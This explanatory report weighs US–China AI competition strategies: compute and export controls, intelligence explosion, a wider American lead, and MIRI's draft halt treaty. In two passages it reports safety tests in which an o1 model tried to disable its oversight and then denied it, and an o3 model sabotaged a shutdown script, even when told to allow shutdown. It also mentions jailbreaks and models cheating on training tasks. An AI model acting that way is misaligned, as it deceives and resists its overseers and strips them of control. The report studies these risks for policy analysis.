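# US–China AI competition: arms control or a wider national lead

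## Why advanced AI became a question of national power

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments regard it as a source of economic and military strength. In 2017, China's government set targets to catch up with the leading AI nations by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Biden administration concentrated on holding China back. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a study from the bank's geopolitics centre, traces that choice to a belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China achieved it first. Definitions of AGI vary, but it broadly means AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. The Trump administration has since given more weight to commercial leadership,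 while still making faster progress at the frontier a priority.

Strategists dispute whether coming second would really be irreversible. The dispute starts from the way companies build AI.

### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. Its developers need data, algorithms and compute. For a language model, the data includes a significant share of all the text on the internet. Algorithms are the procedures by which a model learns from the data. Compute is processing power, mostly from specialised AI chips in datacentres, which developers use to train, run and research AI models.

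The model is a neural network, in effect a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the chips pass data through the network and adjust the weights a little each time to improve its outputs. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a recent frontier training run took around 10²⁶ calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), which requires hundreds of thousands of chips to finish in a reasonable time. After training, the weights are stored as a computer file, and the company runs copies of it to answer users. At OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, the final training run accounted for less than a quarter of compute spending on research and development. The rest went to experiments, dead ends and unreleased models.

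Governments cannot control these inputs equally well. Algorithms and data are information, and once someone publishes them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. A thief can copy a trained model too. Chips are physical objects, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that this makes compute the best place to intervene. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect an unwanted user, and two users cannot have the same processing power at the same time. Officials can also count chips and compare their specifications. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.

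Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues noted that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the power capacity of the largest AI datacentre has since doubled about every ten months. The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to compile a catalogue, *AI data centers*, which in September 2026 covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. The method works in China as well. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s and draws 170 megawatts, based partly on visible cooling equipment and partly on assumptions about which chips are inside.

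But that catalogue omits over half of the world's AI compute, and Sastry and colleagues list ways that tracking AI development through its hardware could fail. A government could put a datacentre underground or inside another industrial plant. Satellite images of a known site do not show what its chips are computing. To find that out, an inspector needs the owner's records or some technical means of monitoring. Developers may learn to spread one training run over many smaller sites. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for a given level of ability, so a limit that is safe one year may be too loose the next.

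### Who holds the chip supply chain

An AI chip passes through several countries before it reaches a datacentre. A firm such as Nvidia designs it and sends the design to TSMC, a manufacturer whose plants are mostly in Taiwan. TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon, with features smaller than a virus. Memory makers supply stacks of very fast memory, which TSMC joins to the processor in one package. The holders of the main links in this supply chain are as follows, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) and JPMorganChase.

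| Link | Main holders | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Critical minerals | Chinese producers | China |
| Wafers and chemicals | Japanese firms, with German firms strong in high-quality wafers | Japan, Germany |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD; separately, Huawei | United States; China |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
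| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

The supply chain for AI compute is highly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 per cent of the world's advanced chip fabrication. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71 per cent of all AI compute at the end of 2025. Expansion is slow because every link in the chain has to grow together, and in late 2025 the main bottleneck was memory.

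No single country controls the whole supply chain. The United States leads in design, but it depends on Taiwan for fabrication and on the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments to keep the best tools and parts from China. China's hold on minerals lets it withhold supplies in return. Beijing restricted mineral exports in 2025, and JPMorganChase reports that Washington has been reluctant to retaliate while it still needs those minerals.

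American export controls restrict the sale of chips and chipmaking machines to China, which has pushed Chinese firms to build their own supply chain. Huawei designs the chips, SMIC fabricates them without EUV machines, and CXMT is learning to make the memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese companies also use foreign chips. Including those, China has received about 10 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 and the United States 72 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

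### How an intelligence explosion would work

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many of the strategists who fear a decisive race expect superintelligence to arrive soon after AGI through an intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that would follow if AI systems did most AI research.

The argument is that AI systems will at some point be able to do most AI research as well as the people a company employs, because the work is largely having ideas, writing code, running experiments and reading the results, all on computers. The company would then run many copies at once, which would work faster than people and without rest. They would find better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same chips. Researchers describe this as growth in effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The company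 would use the new methods to train a better model, which would do the same research and find the next improvement sooner.

Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how much better each generation of AI is at research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 12 months. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the next two take six months and three months, and any number of doublings fits within two years, until some physical limit stops the process. If each doubling instead takes a fifth longer than the one before, the next two take about 14 months and 17 months, and progress slows even though AI does all the work.

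The need to run experiments would limit how much AI could speed up AI research. If final training runs already use less than half of research compute, as Ostrovsky reports, then a million AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips. They could choose better experiments and learn more from each, but nobody knows how much more. They also couldn't increase the supply of chips quickly, because the largest datacentres take up to two years to build and EUV lithography took decades to develop. An intelligence explosion, if it comes, would therefore begin with software improvements, on chips that companies already have.

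AI in December 2026 already does part of this work. The strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of essays by McGuire, Duffy and four other fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that a year earlier a leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded half the time on tasks of nearly five hours. Two years before that, the figure was about two minutes. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic released Mythos, which JPMorganChase says found security flaws that the best human experts had missed, and stronger models have followed. ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users by June.

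The council's fellows disagreed about where this leads. Chris McGuire thought that AI "takeoff" might be starting and that compute was becoming the world's most critical strategic asset. Michael Horowitz considered superintelligence unlikely and compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which had large effects through adoption. Both wrote at the start of 2026. Progress since then fits McGuire's expectation of speed better, but it does not refute Horowitz's view, since very capable models may take a long time to change an economy or an army.

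### Two dangers and four strategies

The first danger strategists see in the explosion is that one state could gain overwhelming power. A lead is the time by which one country's best AI is ahead of another's, and McGuire put the American lead at seven months in early 2026. Seven months is not much at the ordinary pace of progress. But if the leader's AI systems made its research ten times faster, it would make almost six years of progress at the old rate in the seven months before its rival reached the same point. It might then design new weapons, or break into the rival's military networks easily enough to leave it defenceless. To do so, the leader would have to turn its software into usable power before the rival stole the model, caught up or attacked.

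The other danger is that a state can lose control of its own AI through misalignment, which means that the system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers train models by rewarding behaviour they can measure, which is not always the behaviour they want, and a model that has learned the wrong goal may still behave well during testing. Kat Duffy, another of the council's fellows, cites an early case in which OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable its oversight mechanism during safety tests and then denied having done so. Such tests show that a model can behave this way but provide little evidence of how often it would in ordinary use. An intelligence explosion would increase this danger because AI systems would be building their successors faster than people could check the work. A superintelligent system that escaped control would endanger every country, whichever one had built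 it.

The two fears give governments conflicting incentives. A government afraid of a rival's dominance has reason to hurry, but hurrying leaves it less time to test what it builds. Hurrying also frightens the rival, which may act while it still can.

There are four competing strategies. Some people want the United States to widen its lead, using its advantage in chips to stay so far ahead that no rival can overtake it, and perhaps to use part of that lead to work on safety. Others want the United States and China to halt or slow development together under an arms control agreement, with inspections and technical measures to verify that both comply. A third group wants each state to deter its rivals by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to giving its owner dominance. A fourth group rejects the idea of a decisive race and wants governments to prepare for a long, open-ended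 competition in building and using AI.

Export controls, inspections and sabotage all act on chips or the buildings that house them, so compute matters to very different plans. It matters less to people who doubt that the US–China rivalry is a race. Jessica Brandt, also writing in the council's collection, compares the competition to a decathlon, in which stamina and versatility count for more than one burst of speed.

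### Forecasts, scenarios, exercises and models

No government has yet faced a rival close to building superintelligence, so strategists have to imagine or calculate what would happen. They do this in several ways that are easy to confuse.

McGuire forecast that, if the trend held, AI systems in 2026 would be able to complete projects on their own that take a person a week. Systems can now do tasks that take a person a day or more, which is well on the way to a week but still short of it.

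A recommendation scenario describes how events could go if governments followed a particular plan, though it may read just like a forecast. Writing the plan out month by month is a good way to find gaps in it, such as a step that needs chips nobody has set aside yet or an inspector nobody has trained yet. The scenario is not evidence that real leaders would make the choices in it, because its author made those choices for them.

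In an exercise, people play governments or companies and respond to events set by an organiser. Unlike a written scenario, an exercise can surprise the organiser, because players may discover options or misunderstandings that no planner had thought of. But if three teams out of four choose to attack, that does not mean the chance of war is 75 per cent, because the players are few, they risk nothing, and the briefing shapes what they do. If the organiser tells them that superintelligence is a year away, they will act on it at once, whereas a real president would first hear advisers argue about whether it was true.

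A quantitative model turns stated assumptions into numbers, and its main use is to find out which assumptions matter. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, a range too wide to support an argument that needs the exact figure. Its estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 is also uncertain, but even the inputs most favourable to Huawei raise that output from under 4 per cent of Nvidia's compute to only 6 per cent, so no value in the range would bring Huawei close to Nvidia this year.

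## The case for widening the American lead

Supporters of a wider American lead think it would protect the United States against both a rival's dominance and the loss of control over AI.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* begins with military power. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, but the coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks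 while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could make a war as lopsided as the Gulf War. Even nuclear weapons might not protect the weaker side, since better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its launchers. In a very fast intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might be enough. The Gulf War shows what a gap in weapons can do once the weapons are in the field, but it isn't evidence that AI could open such a gap in three years. The leading country would still have to build and test the weapons, and Aschenbrenner allows that unknown frictions could slow this down.

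He also warned Americans not to assume that export controls had already put China out of the race. He argued that China could make adequate chips without EUV machines, and that in a decade it had added about as much generating capacity as the whole United States had. It could also steal algorithms or the weights of a finished model from American companies with poor security. Chinese chip production has so far fallen well short of what he thought possible. Theft is still a danger because it would spare China the cost of training a model, though China would still need chips to run it.

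The lead matters for safety because developers might need to stop for, say, six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or give much of their compute to research on controlling their systems. Aschenbrenner calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. A six-month delay would use up nearly all of the seven-month lead that McGuire estimated for early 2026, but only a quarter of a two-year lead. If the United States were only two months ahead, Aschenbrenner expects it would not slow down.

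Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear an accident would also believe that a few months' delay could leave it behind for good. Each party would therefore be tempted to leave or break the agreement and race ahead ("breakout"). He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could have won a war by cheating and building more. If both had given up all their warheads, the first to rebuild would have had a decisive advantage, and he thinks a ban on superintelligence would be just as fragile. This argument depends on a few months being decisive. If they are not, cheating gains less and the other side has time to respond.

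Aschenbrenner would negotiate later, when China could see that it was going to lose. The United States would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

Another chapter, *The Project*, predicts that the American government will take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the government, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could withstand all-out Chinese espionage. He also thinks it reckless to leave a chief executive in command of what would at first be the most powerful weapon.

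Little of the political programme has happened. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, judged in May that most of the essay's technical and infrastructure forecasts had come true or were on course. But the companies had not merged, Congress had not approved the trillions in funding, and export controls had loosened. Aschenbrenner's deadline for the government project has not yet passed.

### A coalition of democracies

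Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The members would secure the AI supply chain and keep chips from their adversaries. They would use the resulting lead to gain a military advantage, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported them.

Amodei set out fuller terms in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Members would trade chips and chipmaking machines freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. They would also defend one another, coordinate their safety rules and renounce AI-powered repression at home. Amodei hopes the benefits would draw in less natural allies over time, and ideally the whole world. He sees the military stakes much as Aschenbrenner does, comparing a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World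 War. But he does not want to hand the technology to the state. He worries that neither governments nor companies can safely control it alone, and he wants checks on both.

Anthropic applied this thinking to China in *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership*, published in May 2026. The scenarios are recommendations, written to persuade American officials to act that year.

| | If Washington acts | If Washington does not act |
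|---|---|---|
| Chinese access to American chips | Well-funded enforcement cuts smuggling and offshore use | Smuggling, offshore use and licensed sales continue |
| Copying of American models | The government and companies disrupt it | It continues on a large scale |
| American lead in models | 12–24 months and growing | A few months |
| World market | American AI dominates outside a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and datacentres spread quickly |
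| Cyber security | Democracies use better AI to close off attacks | Chinese hackers gain more access to infrastructure |

In the favourable scenario, China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. This lead of 12 to 24 months is Anthropic's judgement rather than a modelled estimate. The company also has a commercial interest in the policies, since they would hold back its competitors. It does not describe the contest as a race with a finish line, and it warns that a country with slightly weaker models could still come out ahead by deploying them faster.

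Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks the talks are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. If the two countries were level, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A large lead would relieve that pressure and give Washington something to bargain with.

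The company backs this up with evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results from safety evaluations. In tests by a US government centre, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But this evidence doesn't show that a wider American lead would make Chinese developers more careful. A developer falling further behind could equally cut its testing to catch up. The bargaining power that comes with a lead is similarly limited, because a country far ahead has less need to offer anything in return.

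### How the lead would grow

**Chips and chipmaking machines.** Exporters need a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send advanced AI chips to China. Limits on chips reduce what Chinese companies can train and run now, while limits on machines keep China from making its own chips later. China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, but its factories still use older lithography tools, which need spare parts and servicing. Anthropic wants tighter controls on those as well. Testifying for the company before a Senate committee, Tarun Chhabra said that access to chips and the tools to make them is the most important factor within American control that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025).

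Critics often object that controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main industrial plan and chip fund years before the controls began, and that Chinese executives say their main constraint is a shortage of chips. The executives' statements are good evidence that the controls hurt China today. It is harder to say whether the controls will leave China with a stronger chip industry in ten years, because nobody can observe how much Beijing would have spent without them.

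Smuggling weakens the export controls. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip can rent one in another country over the internet. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models this way in Southeast Asia. Until recently, American law did little to stop this because it covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

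**Copying by distillation.** In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This gives the developer some of the benefit of expensive research for the price of the answers. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this. It wants Congress to make such copying explicitly illegal and wants American companies to share information about attempts. In September 2025 it barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from its models, wherever they operate. Such a ban is hard to enforce because a customer with a false identity looks like any other until the provider notices its pattern of questions. Distillation also takes compute, so chip controls may limit it too.

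**Model security.** Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the model itself rather than the imitation that distillation produces. Aschenbrenner wants key researchers strictly vetted and constantly monitored, work done in secure government rooms and datacentres physically protected. Algorithms are harder to protect than weights because people carry them in their heads. He thinks an insider could explain the essential ideas in an hour-long call.

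**Faster building at home.** The largest planned datacentres need enormous amounts of electricity, and American projects can wait years for permits. In 2025, Anthropic asked the US government to speed up energy construction and strengthen chip controls (Semafor, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*). Announcements are a poor guide to what companies will build. The Stargate project, which President Trump announced in January 2025 as a $500 billion investment, had spent far less than planned by mid-2026.

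### American rules in late 2026

American policy has followed this strategy only in part. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which widened chip controls and added controls on the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

In January 2026 BIS loosened the rules for China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* covers Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and equivalent or weaker chips. BIS had refused applications to sell these chips to China by default, and now reviews them case by case. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), the conditions include a cap on volume, third-party testing and a 25 per cent tariff. Amodei told Bloomberg that the decision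 was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (*Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026). Anthropic's unfavourable scenario for 2028 includes licensed sales of American chips.

The first of two later steps to tighten the rules came on 31 May, when BIS reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or parent in China, even if the chips go to another country. The reminder did little about chips already delivered. Datacentres that had received them without a valid licence could keep using them until further notice, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explained in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026).

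The larger change came on 19 November, when a rule on remote access took effect. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips for datacentres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a qualifying American company (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Companies with pending or continuing sales have 90 days to obtain the new licences (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule deals with the offshore datacentres that Anthropic wanted closed to Chinese companies, but it is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

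Administration officials disagree about how far to go. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule, although BIS is the agency that issues export controls. The announcement came days before Trump was due to meet the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) describes a dispute between officials over sales of Nvidia's chips abroad.

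Washington has also restricted models in a way that is hard to reconcile with building a coalition. On 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Because the order applied to foreign users in general, it affected allies as well as adversaries, and a country that can lose access overnight has less reason to rely on American AI.

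### The argument that arms control would be a disaster

Some supporters of a wider lead would welcome an agreement with China once the lead is secure. Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist and founder of semiconductor companies, reject the idea altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) first argue that the United States and China want incompatible world orders, and that AI is a means for each to get its way. They argue that a treaty would not resolve that conflict, so neither government would keep to a limit that deprived it of an important advantage.

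Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China would sign a treaty only to gain an advantage. It is behind in models and chips, so a general slowdown would help it catch up. American courts and agencies would enforce the treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party could ignore it. They compare this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet violations during the Cold War. They add that a country that honors a treaty stops learning about the weapons it has given up, while one that cheats keeps learning.

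Supporters of a wider lead do not think anyone could check compliance with an arms control agreement on AI. Inspectors can count missiles, but they could not tell from the equipment whether an AI model was drafting a contract or planning a fraud. Supporters also expect international cooperation to spread the technology. They cite Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programmes.

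They conclude that the United States should deny its adversaries chips, machines, cloud services, software and talent, and move as quickly as possible itself. They cite estimates that control over the key inputs will last five to ten years, and they expect it to last ten only if governments enforce strict controls.

Dodge and Hochberg say that inspectors cannot monitor or cap computing time, which is in tension with their call for controls on cloud access and on chips already in use around the world. To enforce those controls, governments would have to know who holds the chips and who is using them, which is much of what a treaty's inspectors would need to know. Controls on lithography machines avoid this problem because officials can monitor the few firms that make the machines without entering China.

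Their account of history is also one-sided. Aschenbrenner, who does not favor an AI treaty, counts the nuclear agreements of the 1980s as a success because they cut arsenals substantially and left neither side vulnerable. Past cheating is a reason to doubt an agreement that relies on trust, but a treaty might still work if each side could catch the other cheating in time.

### Accidents and provocation

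Dodge and Hochberg report a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven. They conclude that the spread of such systems is dangerous, but they still want the United States to build its own at top speed. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente strategy harms American security whatever one thinks of China, because if nobody knows how to control superintelligence, the country that builds it first will also be the first to lose control of it.

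Aschenbrenner and Anthropic would answer that a lead gives the United States time to solve this problem. The strength of that answer depends on how the country gets its lead. Chip controls and better security slow China down, so the lead can grow without American developers going any faster. Building faster at home also widens the lead, but it leaves fewer years to learn how to control dangerous systems before they arrive.

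Someone must also decide to use the lead to pause. A company that paused alone would lose ground to its American rivals long before China caught up, which is one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting a single government project. Without such a project, or rules that bind every American developer, a national lead of two years could still leave each company only weeks ahead of the next.

Another objection is that the strategy may provoke China. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes Aschenbrenner's claim that he is only describing what governments will do. It argues that when influential people present AI as a struggle for national survival, governments on both sides are more likely to treat it as one. The reply draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who found that states in the twentieth century failed to remove threats to all of humanity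 because they put national defence first.

China's 2025 limits on mineral exports give this objection only a little support. Beijing had set out to lead the world in AI well before the United States restricted advanced AI chips, so American policy cannot have created that ambition.

The United States, as the coalition's leader, may also frighten countries other than China. A critic in the magazine *Current Affairs* accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to arm an American government that had just invaded another country. Amodei does want to make safeguards against abuse by democratic governments a condition of joining the coalition, but other members would probably struggle to expel the United States because it supplies most of the chips.

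Provoking China would be most dangerous near the end of the race. Aschenbrenner expects strong incentives to disable a rival's datacentres before its lead becomes irreversible, and other strategists would base deterrence on the threat of such sabotage. His proposed deal is partly meant to avert a desperate attack of this kind, but the United States would offer it when China had the most reason to strike. China would also have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that would soon be able to disarm it, and Aschenbrenner suggests no way to hold the United States to that promise.

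## The case for a treaty: halting development or slowing it together

Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it could see that it was losing. Supporters of a treaty want a deal earlier, while neither government has superintelligence and neither has to trust the other's promises about how it would use it. Their main reason is misalignment, which is also why Tegmark opposes the race. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that did technical work on misalignment before turning towards policy in 2023, sees the race as a coordination problem. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that nobody gains from building machines that go rogue, but that AI brings benefits too. A country that stops alone gives up those benefits and still faces the danger.

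*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning any AI system whose training used more than an agreed amount of compute. Two much more detailed designs have followed. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI drafted an agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, another nonprofit, published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China keep developing AI but slow it down together.

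### Why MIRI's researchers prefer a halt

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four ways governments could respond to advanced AI. In a halt, all countries stop frontier development until they have good reason to think it can continue safely. In a US national project, the government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development everywhere. Barnett and Scher base this strategy on the writings of Aschenbrenner and Amodei. A light-touch policy leaves development to private companies, much as now. In the fourth response, countries hold AI back by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

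Barnett and Scher rated each strategy on four dangers, including "lock-in", a bad outcome that nobody can later undo, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship.

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

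These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. The ratings also make a halt look better because they assume governments have already put one in place. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of achieving a halt separately, as a drawback, and they admit that a halt is not a complete strategy because it has to end somehow.

They accept that the national project could keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and let one authority impose safeguards, but they reject it because too much has to go right. The project must keep its lead, stop its technology from spreading, avoid a war, get past any technical limits, build aligned AI, turn better AI into a decisive advantage, and prevent anyone from using it to seize power at home. If, for illustration, it had an independent 90 per cent chance of managing each of these seven things, it would have only a 48 per cent chance of managing them all. A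 treaty also needs many things to go right, so the argument weakens confidence in the national project more than it supports any particular alternative.

Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch" first, rather than stop AI development immediately. It would consist of the laws, institutions and technical tools that would let countries stop together if they decided to. They think people who doubt that AI will escape control should want an Off Switch too, since the same tools would help against terrorism and other threats to national security.

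The case for using the switch depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. In a 2023 survey at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. These figures are opinions about something that has never happened, so nobody can check them against a record. But Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear power regulators take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

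Scher and colleagues also think developers are not on course to solve misalignment in time. Developers still cannot reliably stop users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, or stop models from cheating on their training tasks. Scher and colleagues infer that developers will fail at the harder problem of controlling a system more intelligent than its makers, which they may get only one chance to solve.

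### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want a worldwide agreement led by the two countries, and have written a complete draft in fifteen articles.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council. Both would have to agree before the council did anything new. The council would set the budget, appoint a director-general and approve "challenge inspections", in which inspectors visit a site that another party finds suspicious. A Coalition Technical Body would run the restrictions and the monitoring, but either country could veto its decisions.

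Each party would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft by Scher and colleagues defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No government could safely test whether a system met that definition. The draft would therefore also ban work that brings superintelligence materially closer, and the parties would assume that anyone who trained a model above the limits without permission was trying to build it.

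The main limits apply to the number of calculations in a training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² calculations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The upper limit is only about a hundredth of the compute used in a recent frontier training run. It is also lower than the compute used to train some much smaller 2025 models, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a successor to the best of them. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting it too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it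 too low.

The parties would enforce these limits by controlling chips. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Governments would have to locate existing chips as well as track new ones, since a hidden stock could be dangerous no matter how many other chips were monitored. Inspectors would initially need continuing physical access to the chips. Their first task would be to tell whether the chips were running an existing model, which the agreement allows, or training a new one.

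The 16-chip limit makes a large secret training run very slow. A cluster of 16 H100s would take two years to make 10²⁴ calculations at its full rated speed, which real training runs do not reach. But the same cluster could pass 10²² in about a week. The limit therefore does much to enforce the ban on large runs, but little to make owners report medium-sized ones.

Limits on chips would also weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years an unmonitored training run of just under 10²² calculations could match one that takes 10²⁴ today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years' progress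 at the usual rate. Eventually an ordinary computer might be enough to train a dangerous system, and Scher and colleagues do not think governments could or should monitor everyone's computers.

For this reason, they would make research into more capable general AI illegal. Specialised work, such as on self-driving cars, could continue. They expect the ban to affect only thousands or tens of thousands of people, because few have the necessary skills. Governments would check on these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also check the methods used in the medium-sized training runs that the agreement permits. A method that was not on the approved list would be a sign that someone had done forbidden research.

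A state that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If it pursued superintelligence anyway, members could apply diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions, and then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work. The draft includes a dispute-settlement procedure meant to prevent needless attacks. Scher and colleagues want stricter enforcement than under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which 191 countries have joined but which did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. They think the world could not survive even one such failure with superintelligence. Their treaty therefore ultimately depends on a threat of sabotage, though most countries would have agreed in advance on what justified it.

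The halt would last until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest governments wait for a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that its methods work, and a single development project that the whole world can monitor. Governments might also want answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk, but they want the agreement to be able to last decades in case that is not enough.

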